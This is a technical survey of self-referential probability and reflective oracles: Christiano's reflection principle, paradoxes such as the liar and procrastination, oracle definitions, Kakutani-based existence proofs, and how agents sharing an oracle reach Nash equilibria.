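The principle also limits the agent's mistakes about its own probabilities. If P(φ) is less than a, the agent is certain that Pr('φ') is less than a, and gives probability 0 to any range that starts at a or higher. Likewise, if P(φ) is greater than b, the agent gives probability 0 to any range that ends at b or lower. So if the agent gives positive probability to "Pr('φ') is between a and b, inclusive", then P(φ) is in that range.

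Now let G be the sentence "my probability is below one half", so that G holds if and only if Pr('G') < 1/2.

- If P(G) < 1/2, the agent is certain that Pr('G') < 1/2. That is G itself, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- If P(G) > 1/2, the agent is certain that Pr('G') > 1/2. Then G is certainly false and P(G) = 0, again a contradiction.
- So P(G) = 1/2.

If the agent were also certain that Pr('G') is exactly 1/2, it could conclude that G is false, and P(G) would have to be 0. Under the reflection principle, it is certain only that Pr('G') lies within any given interval around 1/2 with rational endpoints, such as 0.499 to 0.501. It cannot tell which side of 1/2 the value falls on, and assigns probability 1/2 to the value being below 1/2. In Alice's position, such an agent would have a degree of belief of exactly 1/2 and miss the promotion, but could not work this out in advance.

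Other treatments give up something else. Campbell-Moore develops one that gives an agent a set of probability functions, and another that keeps ordinary probabilities but revises them in an endless sequence with no clearly correct stage. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment. The reflection principle keeps a single probability for each sentence, and the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues approaches the same probability on a series of sentences similar to G.

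### Why such probabilities exist

The argument about G shows what a reflective agent must believe about one sentence. There are infinitely many others, and they can refer to one another, so we need a proof that some P satisfies the principle for all of them. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sets out the steps:

1. Consider all coherent probabilities on the enlarged language that give the theory's axioms probability 1. At this stage Pr need not match P. Each assignment is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one per sentence, so we can treat it as a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. These points form a compact set, which means that any sequence of them has a subsequence converging to a point in the set. The set is also convex, because a weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent.
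2. For each assignment P, write down its reflection axioms. These are all the statements a < Pr('φ') < b for which P(φ) really does lie between a and b.
3. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give every one of these axioms probability 1. They describe P correctly, though they may differ from P on other matters.
4. Check that f(P) is never empty. We can take a model of the theory and interpret Pr as P, which makes all the axioms true. Check also that f(P) is convex, and that correct description survives limits: if Q₁ describes P₁, Q₂ describes P₂ and so on, and the two sequences converge to Q and P, then Q describes P.
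5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now applies, and gives a P that belongs to f(P). This P describes itself correctly, which is the reflection principle.

Step 4 requires the inequalities to be strict. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so are the probabilities of φ under all the later assignments in the sequence. Those assignments give probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is between a and b, so the limit does too. This argument would not work if P(φ) were exactly a.

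The fixed point for G can be seen on a graph with P(G) on the horizontal axis and the values that f(P) allows for G on the vertical axis. f(P) allows only the value 1 when P(G) is below 1/2, and only 0 when it is above. At 1/2, the axioms don't determine which side of 1/2 Pr('G') is on, so f(P) allows every value from 0 to 1, and the graph has a vertical line there. Fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal, which happens halfway down that line. With exact self-knowledge, f(P) would allow only 0 at 1/2. The graph would then jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so there would be no fixed point.

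The same graph shows that the principle can leave the agent's beliefs undetermined. A truth-teller is a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above one half". Its graph runs along 0, rises vertically at 1/2 and continues along 1, so it meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) finds no obvious way to choose among these three values. By contrast, a theorem of Martin Löb shows that any sentence equivalent to its own provability in PA is provable.

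MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and as what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. That description is generous, because the reflection principle requires an agent's probabilities to be accurate about themselves but not about arithmetic. For example, it allows the agent to give "PA is consistent" a probability of one half. The principle gets around the obstacle to self-description without supplying the truth predicate that Tarski ruled out.

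### What happens at the endpoints

The principle gives no guarantee when a probability is exactly at an endpoint of an interval. The clearest case is a sentence H that holds if and only if Pr('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain that Pr('H') < 1, which is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(H) = 1, and the agent is certain that its probability for H is less than 1 when it is actually 1.

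It is wrong by less than any fraction it can name, since it is also certain that Pr('H') is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. In any model where all of these statements are true, Pr('H') falls short of 1 by a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. The standard numbers include no such amount, so a model drawn from the agent's distribution is nonstandard with probability 1.

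So a reflective agent cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. For each n, it is certain that Pr('H') is at least 1 − 1/n. The condition would make it certain that this holds for every n, hence that Pr('H') is 1 and H is false. The agent gives that probability 0. (This also means that the undefinability result for Gaifman's condition does not apply to reflective agents.)

This rounding can affect what an agent does. Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point, and on each day it presses exactly when its probability of pressing on some later day is below 9/10. Let Eₙ be "the agent presses on some day after day n", and suppose P(Eₙ) were below 9/10 for some n. P(Eₙ₊₁) can't be higher, because Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ. By the reflection principle, the agent would be certain that Pr('Eₙ₊₁') is below 9/10, and so certain that it presses on day n + 1. That would make Eₙ certain, a contradiction. So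 P(Eₙ) is at least 9/10 for every n, and the agent never presses the button, despite always being confident that it will press it later.

Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky, writing up results from a December 2013 workshop, describes a counterpart for proofs that involves an infinite series of theories extending PA. Each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that all of these theories have only nonstandard models. Such a model can contain a button press that comes after infinitely many steps, which does not achieve the goal of getting the button pressed.

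### Can the agent know that it is reflective?

Self-trust was one reason for wanting the principle. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it proves φ, so an agent that relies on PA's proofs cannot prove in PA that they are trustworthy. A reflective agent does better in one respect, because if it gives positive probability to Pr('φ') lying in a closed interval, then P(φ) lies in that interval. But we know this by reasoning about the agent from outside its own system.

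The *Walkthrough* notes that a reflective P cannot be certain of the general statement that it is reflective. We can get a stronger conclusion from H. Let R be the statement that Pr is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. Our argument that P(H) = 1 used only these two properties, so the same argument works for Pr inside the agent's theory, which therefore proves that R implies Pr('H') = 1. But if Pr('H') = 1, then H is false. The agent is certain of H, so it gives R probability 0, even though R is a true description of P. It cannot raise this probability by conditioning on more evidence.

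*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a related result for axiomatic theories. It starts with a minimal theory of probability that includes a rule giving every theorem probability 1. It then adds the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. A sentence like H makes the combination inconsistent. The proof has to apply the rule to a consequence of the new axiom, so the inconsistency comes from the agent being certain of what the axiom implies. The result leaves open whether some model of the original theory makes every instance of the axiom true.

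A weaker principle about averages avoids the problem. It requires only that the agent's expected value for its own estimate of a quantity equal that estimate, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. For a suitable class of quantities, an agent can satisfy this principle and be certain that it does. But the principle is so much weaker that it would allow the agent to think its probability for G is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

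### Reflective probabilities that a machine can approximate

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate one. Pr is also just a symbol added to the language that a reflective P matches, so the agent has no definition of its own probabilities. Christiano asked whether a formula in the original language could define a distribution that is reflective about that formula.

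*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, gives such a formula. Once P is defined this way, the base theory might prove facts about the formula's output. If those facts conflicted with the reflection axioms of some candidate P, no coherent assignment could describe that candidate, and step 4 of the existence proof would fail.

The solution is to make the formula unpredictable to the theory. The procedure it defines first searches for a proof that its own output will not match some finite list of values. If it finds one, it outputs exactly those values. The theory would then have proved something false about a calculation whose actual result it can also prove, so a consistent theory contains no such proof and cannot rule out any finite pattern of output. When the search fails, the procedure uses a halting oracle to build a complete extension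 of a theory stating that Pr is coherent and reflective, and it reads off the values of Pr to any required precision. The resulting distribution is limit-computable. It cannot be computable, because no program computes coherent probabilities over PA.

The post raises the worry that this removes much of the benefit, because the theory can now prove hardly anything specific about the agent's beliefs. Christiano replied that this probably doesn't matter, because the agent can condition on observations of its own probabilities as long as the distribution is not dogmatically wrong about itself. He thought the more important next step was to find a distribution that gives its own reflection principle a probability above 0, which requires a weaker principle.

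### From one agent to several

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) applies these ideas to agents that predict one another. A perfect Bayesian agent should know everything that happens in each world it considers possible, including what the other agents in that world do. If those agents are equally powerful, the diagonal argument seems to rule this out. Game theory has long avoided this problem by letting players choose at random. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If either player's choice were predictable, the other could exploit it, and the predictable player would want to change. The only stable outcome is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

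Fallenstein used the same randomness in a device that compares sentences. The device takes two sentences φ and ψ that cannot both be true, and outputs 0 or 1. Let θ(φ, ψ) be the probability that it outputs 1. This probability must be 0 if φ is true and 1 if ψ is true, and it can take any value if neither is true. The sentences may mention θ, but they must be open, which means that a sentence true for one θ must also be true for every other θ whose values are close enough on some finite list of pairs. For example, "θ is above 1/2 for this pair" is open, but "θ is exactly 1/2 for this pair" is not. Fallenstein uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that a suitable θ exists, and openness serves the same purpose in the proof as strict inequalities did for Christiano.

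We can use the device to reconstruct the liar paradox. Let φ be "θ(φ, ψ) is above 1/2" and let ψ be "θ(φ, ψ) is below 1/2". If θ(φ, ψ) were above 1/2, φ would be true and θ(φ, ψ) would have to be 0. If θ(φ, ψ) were below 1/2, ψ would be true and θ(φ, ψ) would have to be 1. So θ(φ, ψ) is exactly 1/2, and neither sentence is true. This needs no infinitesimals, because θ takes ordinary real values. However, we cannot ask the device the closed question of whether the value is at least 1/2.

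To choose between two actions, an agent asks about the sentences "the first has a strictly higher expected payoff" and "the second has a strictly higher expected payoff". It takes the first action if the answer is 0 and the second if the answer is 1. If one action is better, the agent always takes it. If they are equally good, it chooses at random with the probability θ supplies, which is still optimal. When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time. Some games have several stable outcomes, just as the truth-teller has three possible probabilities. Fallenstein acknowledged in the comments that the oracle determines which outcome occurs.

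Christiano liked the model but doubted that many people could follow it in this form. In a comment on the post, Christiano suggested asking the oracle about machines instead of sentences, an idea from discussions with Scott Aaronson and Jessica Taylor in the spring of 2013. The oracle would take a number n and a probabilistic machine M, which may use the same oracle. It would return a number within 1/n of the interval from the probability that M outputs 1 to one minus the probability that M outputs 0. If M always halts with a 0 or a 1, the interval is a single point. If M outputs 1 on heads and loops forever on tails, the interval runs from 1/2 to 1.

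The statement that a machine M outputs 1 with probability above p is always open, so it satisfies the topological condition automatically. A machine that has produced an output has consulted the oracle only finitely many times. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then by some finite time the probability that it has done so already exceeds p, and a small enough change in finitely many of the oracle's answer probabilities will keep it above p. Restricting questions to machines gives up some strength, however. Fallenstein's device reveals the truth of any sentence of set theory that doesn't mention θ, because changes in θ cannot affect the sentence's truth, whereas a question about a machine concerns only what some program outputs.

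Fallenstein adopted the suggestion in a follow-up post. According to jessicata's *Forum Digest* (2015), the oracle in that version had to answer 0 for any program that does not halt with every oracle, and a later version left the answers for non-halting programs largely open. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano then published the idea in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), where the oracle compares a machine's probability of outputting 1 with a given threshold. Their version of the liar is a one-line program that asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer, so the oracle has to answer by tossing a fair coin.

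## What conditions must a reflective oracle satisfy?

A query to a reflective oracle is a pair (M, p). M is a probabilistic machine that may itself consult the oracle, and p is a threshold between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 0 or 1, and *Reflective Oracles* places two conditions on its answers:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

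If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may always give the same answer or randomize with any odds. An answer of 1 therefore shows only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 only that it is at most p.

The conditions refer to the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with this same oracle. Changing one of the oracle's answers can therefore change what M does, and that can change which answer is correct. An oracle is reflective if all its answers satisfy the conditions simultaneously.

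The definition also requires the threshold p to be a rational number. Each call to the oracle must use fresh randomness, even if a machine repeats an earlier query. M must halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1.

The conditions are easy to apply to a machine that never queries the oracle. Suppose a machine tosses two fair coins, then outputs 1 on two heads, outputs 0 on one head and one tail, and starts again on two tails. The probability that it tosses forever is 0, so it halts almost surely, and it outputs 1 with probability 1/3. Another machine can find this number by binary search. The oracle returns 0 at threshold 1/2, 1 at 1/4, 0 at 3/8 and 1 at 5/16, so after four queries the probability is known to lie between 5/16 and 3/8. Each further query halves the interval.

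### Machines that ask about themselves

The liar is a machine that queries the oracle about its own output at threshold 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle must answer this query 0 or 1 with equal probability. The liar then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which equals the threshold, so the conditions allow the random answer.

The oracle's odds need not be even, as when the liar queries the oracle at threshold 0.3 instead. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.3, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and the machine would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 0.3, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x must equal 0.3, which means the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. For queries about this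 machine, the oracle has to randomise only at threshold 0.3. If another machine queries the oracle about it at 0.29, the oracle must answer 1, and at 0.31 it must answer 0.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself at 0.5 and outputs the answer. Let x be the probability that it outputs 1. If x is above 0.5, the oracle must answer 1, so x must be 1. If x is below 0.5, the oracle must answer 0, so x must be 0. If x is exactly 0.5, the oracle may give either answer with any probability, so 0.5 is also consistent. The truth-teller sentence could have the same three values under the reflection principle. The conditions allow a different oracle for each value and give no reason to prefer one.

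### What the other requirements are for

Thresholds are rational because a machine has to write p on its tape using finitely many symbols. Using rational thresholds also lets us put all possible queries in a single list, which is useful in proofs about these oracles. The machine's own probability can still be irrational. A binary search can then find it to any accuracy, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it on either side, and no query about that machine is a tie, because p never equals the probability.

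An oracle must use fresh randomness on every call, so one number for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1, describes it completely. This requirement also affects which oracles are reflective. Suppose a liar makes the same query about itself twice, at threshold 0.5, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. If the calls are independent, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². This has to equal 0.5, so x is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.707. If the oracle instead repeated its first answer, the second call would make no difference and x would be 0.5. Independence also lets a machine detect some ties, where the probability it asks about exactly equals the threshold. Two different answers to the same query show that there is a tie, but two matching answers don't rule one out, because the oracle may also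 answer a tie the same way every time.

Without the halting requirement, there might be no reflective oracle. Suppose a machine keeps querying the oracle about itself at threshold 0.5 until it gets a 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 0 with any positive probability, the machine will almost surely get a 0 eventually and output 1, so the oracle should always have answered 1. But if the oracle always answers 1, the machine runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0, so the second condition would require the answer 0. The halting requirement exempts the machine when it runs forever, so the oracle can always answer 1.

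### Machines that may run forever

An agent that treats every program as a possible explanation of what it observes must include programs that may never halt. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5 and run forever with probability 0.2. Definitions of a reflective oracle differ mainly in what they require for programs like this.

In Fallenstein's first version, the oracle always answers 0 about any machine that might fail to halt with some oracle, so it answers 0 about the leaky machine even at threshold 0.1. This rule makes the oracle at least as powerful as a halting oracle. To test whether an ordinary program halts, we can build a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it stops, then query that machine at threshold 0. The oracle answers 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

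The rule is inconvenient for an agent that predicts by imagining a randomly chosen program. A machine that picks a program at random and runs it has some chance of picking one that never stops, so the oracle would answer 0 to every query about that machine. jessicata mentions that predictors based on this version needed a complicated way of "protecting" their queries.

Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, points out that no oracle can identify which of the machines that use it run forever, because of the diagonal argument behind the halting problem. The agent therefore cannot rely on the oracle to leave those machines out, although that would be simpler. The first version avoided the contradiction because its answers were about every possible oracle. A machine that does the opposite of what the oracle reports would run forever with some possible oracles, so the oracle answers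 0, and the machine then halts.

*Multibit reflective oracles* treats every machine as if it produced an endless stream of bits. A query specifies a machine, a string of bits and a threshold for the probability that the machine's output starts with that string. If the machine stops producing output, the oracle fills in the rest of the stream from its own probability distribution. The probability the oracle assigns to a string is always at least the machine's actual probability of producing it.

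So the oracle must give the leaky machine a probability of at least 0.3 for a first bit of 1 and at least 0.5 for a first bit of 0. Because these two must add up to 1, the probability of a 1 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The definition also links each state of a machine to the states that can follow it. For example, if a machine tosses a fair coin, its distribution must be the average of the distributions for the two states it can move to. For the leaky machine, this makes the probability of a 1 equal to 0.3 + 0.2c, where c is the probability the oracle gives the endless loop for a first bit of 1.

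With this change, the agent's predictor can be a machine that picks a program at random and runs it. The oracle fills in any output the program fails to produce, so the predictor defines a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences.

An oracle that answers queries only about single bits is enough to answer queries about whole strings. Fallenstein reports that Marcello Herreshoff had already found a way to build a multibit oracle from a single-bit one, but it needed three tricks. The follow-up post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes an easier way, in which a machine takes all the bits so far as its input and outputs only the next one. The probability that a stream starts with 101 is then the probability of a 1 at the start, times the probability of a 0 after 1, times the probability of a 1 after 10. Each of these comes from single-bit queries. The same format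 suits an agent that acts on its surroundings, because the input can also include the agent's past actions. Most later versions use this format.

### One cut-off or a range of free answers

*Reflective Oracles* states its main definition for machines that halt almost surely and gives a stronger one in an appendix. The first condition stays the same, but the second now requires the oracle to answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For a machine that halts almost surely, that test is equivalent to M outputting 1 with probability less than p. For the leaky machine, the requirement applies only at thresholds above 0.5. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) use this pair of conditions as their definition in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a paper about players who learn to predict one another.

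The oracle can then give any answer about the leaky machine at each threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, regardless of its answers at the others. It could answer 0 at 0.35 and 1 at 0.45, as if the probability were both below 0.35 and above 0.45. To get a single number from such answers, Leike and colleagues run a binary search and average the points where it could end.

For example, suppose the oracle tosses a fair coin for every query in the free range. The search starts at 0.5. If the answer is 1, the search tries only higher thresholds, where the answer is always 0, so it ends at 0.5. This happens in half of all runs. In the others it ends between 0.3 and 0.5, and the average over all runs is about 0.44. This average is a proper probability, but it depends partly on the order in which the search tries the thresholds.

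*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter condition. Every machine and input must have a single cut-off q, which is at least the probability of outputting 1 and at most one minus the probability of outputting 0. The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, and may randomise only at q itself. Wyeth and colleagues call this a step reflective oracle because its answers drop from 1 to 0 in one step. They trace the condition to *Reflective Oracles*, but the appendix of that paper states the looser pair of conditions. The oracle constructed in its proof does, however, have a single cut-off for each machine.

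The table compares what the definitions for single-bit queries require for the leaky machine. The last row uses a cut-off of 0.35 as an example.

| Definition | Answer at 0.2 | Answer at 0.4 | Answer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein's first version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Reflective Oracles*, main definition | free | free | free |
| Leike and colleagues | 1 | free | 0 |
| Wyeth and colleagues, if q = 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

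The cut-offs give a machine that may fail to halt a proper probability distribution, called its completion. In the last row, the completed leaky machine outputs 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 with probability 0.65, so 0.05 of the missing 0.2 has gone to 1 and 0.15 to 0. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the same condition and notes that if a machine halts almost surely, q is its true probability of outputting 1. Completion therefore doesn't change the distribution of such a machine.

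A binary search for q always converges to the same number. If one of its queries happens to land exactly on q, the answer may be random, but q is then an endpoint of the remaining interval and the search closes in on it from one side. This gives us a way to build a machine that behaves like the completed leaky machine and halts almost surely:

1. Start drawing a random number r between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time.
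2. After each digit, make one more query to narrow down the interval that contains q.
3. Output 1 once the digits so far show that r is below the interval, and output 0 once they show that r is above it. Otherwise, go back for another digit.

The procedure outputs 1 with probability q. It could run forever only if r were exactly equal to q, which has probability 0. The procedure is itself a new machine that behaves according to how the oracle assigns the missing probability, and the oracle must answer queries about this machine correctly too.

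The stricter condition also allows more than two possible outputs. Suppose a machine outputs a with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.2 and c with probability 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.2. If the looser condition applied to each symbol separately, the oracle could add the missing 0.2 to each, giving probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.4. Two outputs don't have this problem, because the probability of 0 can be defined as one minus the probability of 1. Wyeth and colleagues instead require a cut-off for every symbol, at least as high as the machine's actual probability of outputting it, and require the cut-offs to add up to 1. In this example, cut-offs of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 would meet both requirements.

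The symbols can also have types, such as the moves open to each player in a game, so that a single oracle can serve players with different moves. The cut-offs then have to add up to 1 within each type, and the oracle treats an output of the wrong type as if the machine had failed to halt. A separate oracle for each type would not work, because the players reason about one another and each oracle would have to answer queries about machines that use the others.

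Wyeth and colleagues say that the looser condition used by Leike and colleagues slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. But they prove the same result for step oracles with a somewhat different construction, so the stricter condition seems better for most purposes.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, object to completion itself. An agent that averages over many programs is supposed to favour simple explanations, but the oracle divides the missing probability arbitrarily, without regard to simplicity, and this affects the agent's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues propose an oracle that answers queries only about the agent's own predictions and gives none of the missing probability to either output. But it limits how often a machine may consult the oracle, and agents that use it can plan only a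 fixed number of steps ahead. The objection is a good reason not to read a completed probability as evidence about a machine that never halts. It matters less for the leaky machine, where the oracle can assign at most 0.2 of the probability arbitrarily.

### What the conditions leave free

The conditions require an oracle's answers to be consistent with one another, and many oracles satisfy them. These oracles all agree about a machine that halts almost surely and never consults the oracle, except possibly on ties, where the threshold equals the machine's probability of outputting 1. The oracle's answer to a tie can determine what another machine does. For example, a machine that tosses one fair coin and outputs 1 on heads gives a tie at threshold 0.5. A second machine that makes this query and outputs the answer might output 1 with probability 0.17 under one reflective oracle and 0.9 under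 another.

The machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself has infinitely many variants, which together allow uncountably many reflective oracles. For example, adding a blank line to its code makes a different program, which queries the oracle about its own code and can have a different answer. For each variant, the oracle's answer can be 0, 0.5 or 1, independently of the others. Every combination is possible because of a result from Wyeth and colleagues. Suppose the machines in a group query the oracle only about machines in that group. If a set of answers about the group is consistent, some reflective oracle gives exactly those answers and is consistent about all other machines too.

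The same result applies to a machine that runs forever on every input without consulting the oracle. It never outputs 0 or 1, so the cut-off can be any number from 0 to 1, and the oracle can have a different cut-off for each input. If the input is the sequence of bits so far, these cut-offs can describe any probability distribution over infinite bit sequences, including distributions that no program could compute. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every such distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all of them, because there are countably many machines but uncountably many distributions.

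Because of this freedom, agents that want to predict one another have to share an oracle. The conditions guarantee correct answers only about machines that use the same oracle, so an agent's oracle may be wrong about another agent that uses a different one, even if both oracles are reflective. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

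## Why do reflective oracles exist, and how hard are they to compute?

Finding the right answer for the liar takes a line of algebra, but a reflective oracle has to answer queries about every machine, and changing one answer can change what infinitely many other machines do. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some set of answers satisfies all the conditions at once. The proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem that Ky Fan published in 1952. Christiano and his coauthors had already used Kakutani's theorem for their reflective probabilities.

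### The existence proof

In this proof, a candidate is a pair of lists. The first gives the probability query(M, p) that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The second gives a guess, eval(M), at the probability that each machine M outputs 1. All the numbers lie between 0 and 1, but nothing yet requires the two lists to agree with each other or with what the machines do. A machine partway through a run counts as a separate machine with its own eval.

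Each candidate has a set of allowed corrections. A correction is another pair of lists, query′ and eval′, that follows these rules:

- query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p. If they are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- If M's first step is to halt with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) is 1 or 0.
- If the first step is an ordinary one that leads to a state N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
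- If the first step is a coin toss, eval′(M) is the average of eval for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's odds.
- If the first step is a query to the oracle, eval′(M) is again an average over the two possible next states, weighted by the candidate's query number for that question.

Suppose a candidate is one of its own corrections. Then, for every T, its eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. These bounds are trivial for T = 0. The rules extend them from each T to the next, because they define a machine's eval by the evals of the states one step later. Since the bounds hold for every T, eval(M) lies between the probability that M outputs 1 and one minus the probability that it outputs 0. By the first rule, the oracle answers 1 at thresholds below eval(M) and 0 at thresholds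 above it. So the oracle is reflective, and eval(M) is the cut-off for M.

It remains to show that such a candidate exists. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one under three conditions:

1. The candidates form a compact, convex set. They do, because they fill a cube with one dimension for each machine and each query.
2. Every candidate's set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex. This holds because the rules either fix a number or leave it free within an interval.
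3. If a sequence of candidates converges, and a sequence of their corrections converges too, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit candidate.

Only the first rule could violate the third condition, since its answer jumps from 0 to 1. It satisfies the condition for the same reason that strict inequalities worked in the reflection principle. If eval(M) is above p in the limit, it is above p for all candidates from some point in the sequence onward, so their corrections have query′(M, p) = 1, and so does the limit. If eval(M) is below p, the same argument gives 0, and a tie allows any answer. Wyeth and colleagues add that stating the third condition with sequences requires a way to measure distance between candidates, which exists because there are only countably many machines and queries.

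The proof also covers the machine from the previous section that keeps querying the oracle about itself at threshold 0.5 until it gets a 0. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and let e be the machine's eval. The rules give e = (1 − q) + qe, so e = 1 or q = 1. If e = 1, then e is above 0.5, so q must be 1. So q is 1 in both cases, and the machine's cut-off can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

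The argument proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't help us find it. It also proves a stronger result. If we choose any set of queries and fix the answers to all the others however we like, there are still answers that satisfy the conditions for every query in the set.

### Asking the oracle which action is better

*Reflective Oracles* applies the result to an agent that follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action whose consequences have the highest expected utility. The agent's world is a program that contains the agent's program. To model the consequences of an action, we replace the agent's output in the world program with that action. Let U₁ and U₀ be the utilities that result from actions 1 and 0. They may be random, and they are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

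The agent could try to estimate the average of each by running the two modified programs many times. But the world may contain a second agent that is doing the same thing, and then each simulates the other forever. The agent instead describes a machine E that runs both programs once and outputs 1 with probability

(U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle about E at threshold 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. As with Fallenstein's device for comparing sentences, the agent always takes the better action, and choosing randomly between equally good actions doesn't lower its expected utility.

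Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and utility is the payment divided by $20. Then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

If the world contains several such agents, each agent's machine E runs a program that includes the other agents, which query the oracle about their own machines. Each agent still takes an action that is best given what the others do, so together they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of possibly random strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

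In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Player 1 wins if the coins match. Let x be the probability that player 1 plays heads, and y the probability that player 2 does. Heads is worth y to player 1 on average, and tails is worth 1 − y. So player 1's machine outputs 1 with probability

(y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.

Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so heads is worth 1 − x and tails is worth x, and player 2's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would make player 1 play heads, so x would be 1. Player 2's machine would then never output 1, and y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0 and y would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is 1/2, and by the same reasoning x is 1/2. Neither agent's program tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle's answers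 to ties.

This result requires fresh randomness on every call. If the oracle always repeated its first answer to a query, player 2 could make the same query as player 1, learn player 1's move, and win every time by doing the opposite.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs is what the agents would play with some reflective oracle, because we can prescribe some of an oracle's answers. Suppose both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Player 1's machine outputs 1 with probability y and player 2's with probability x, and the conditions allow both to play heads, both to play tails, or both to choose each option with probability 1/2.

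*Reflective Oracles* presents this as a foundation for classical game theory in which players need no special status. Game theorists normally have to list the players separately from the rest of the situation, but here the players are parts of the world program. The agents also have no built-in rule to play an equilibrium. Game theory has long struggled to explain why players would settle on the same equilibrium. In this model they do so because they share an oracle that already fixes one, which seems to move the problem to the choice of oracle more than it solves it.

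### Building an oracle out of a game

For a finite set of queries, there is also a more elementary existence proof from game theory. According to *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, the argument that these oracles are equivalent to Nash equilibria first appeared in a forum comment. The version in *Reflective Oracles* takes n queries about machines that consult the oracle at most B times per run, and only about queries in the same set. It constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives the probabilities for an oracle that satisfies the conditions on those queries.

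Each query (M, p) has one main player, and the oracle answers 1 with the same probability that this player chooses 1. The player gets utility p from choosing 0, and its expected utility from choosing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1. It therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, as the conditions require.

Calculating the second payoff requires simulating M's calls to the oracle. Each main player has B copy players, who supply the answers to up to B separate calls. The main players' own choices wouldn't work for this because each main player makes only one. Two calls about the same query would always get the same answer, and a player who switched from 0 to 1 would also change how the machines behave.

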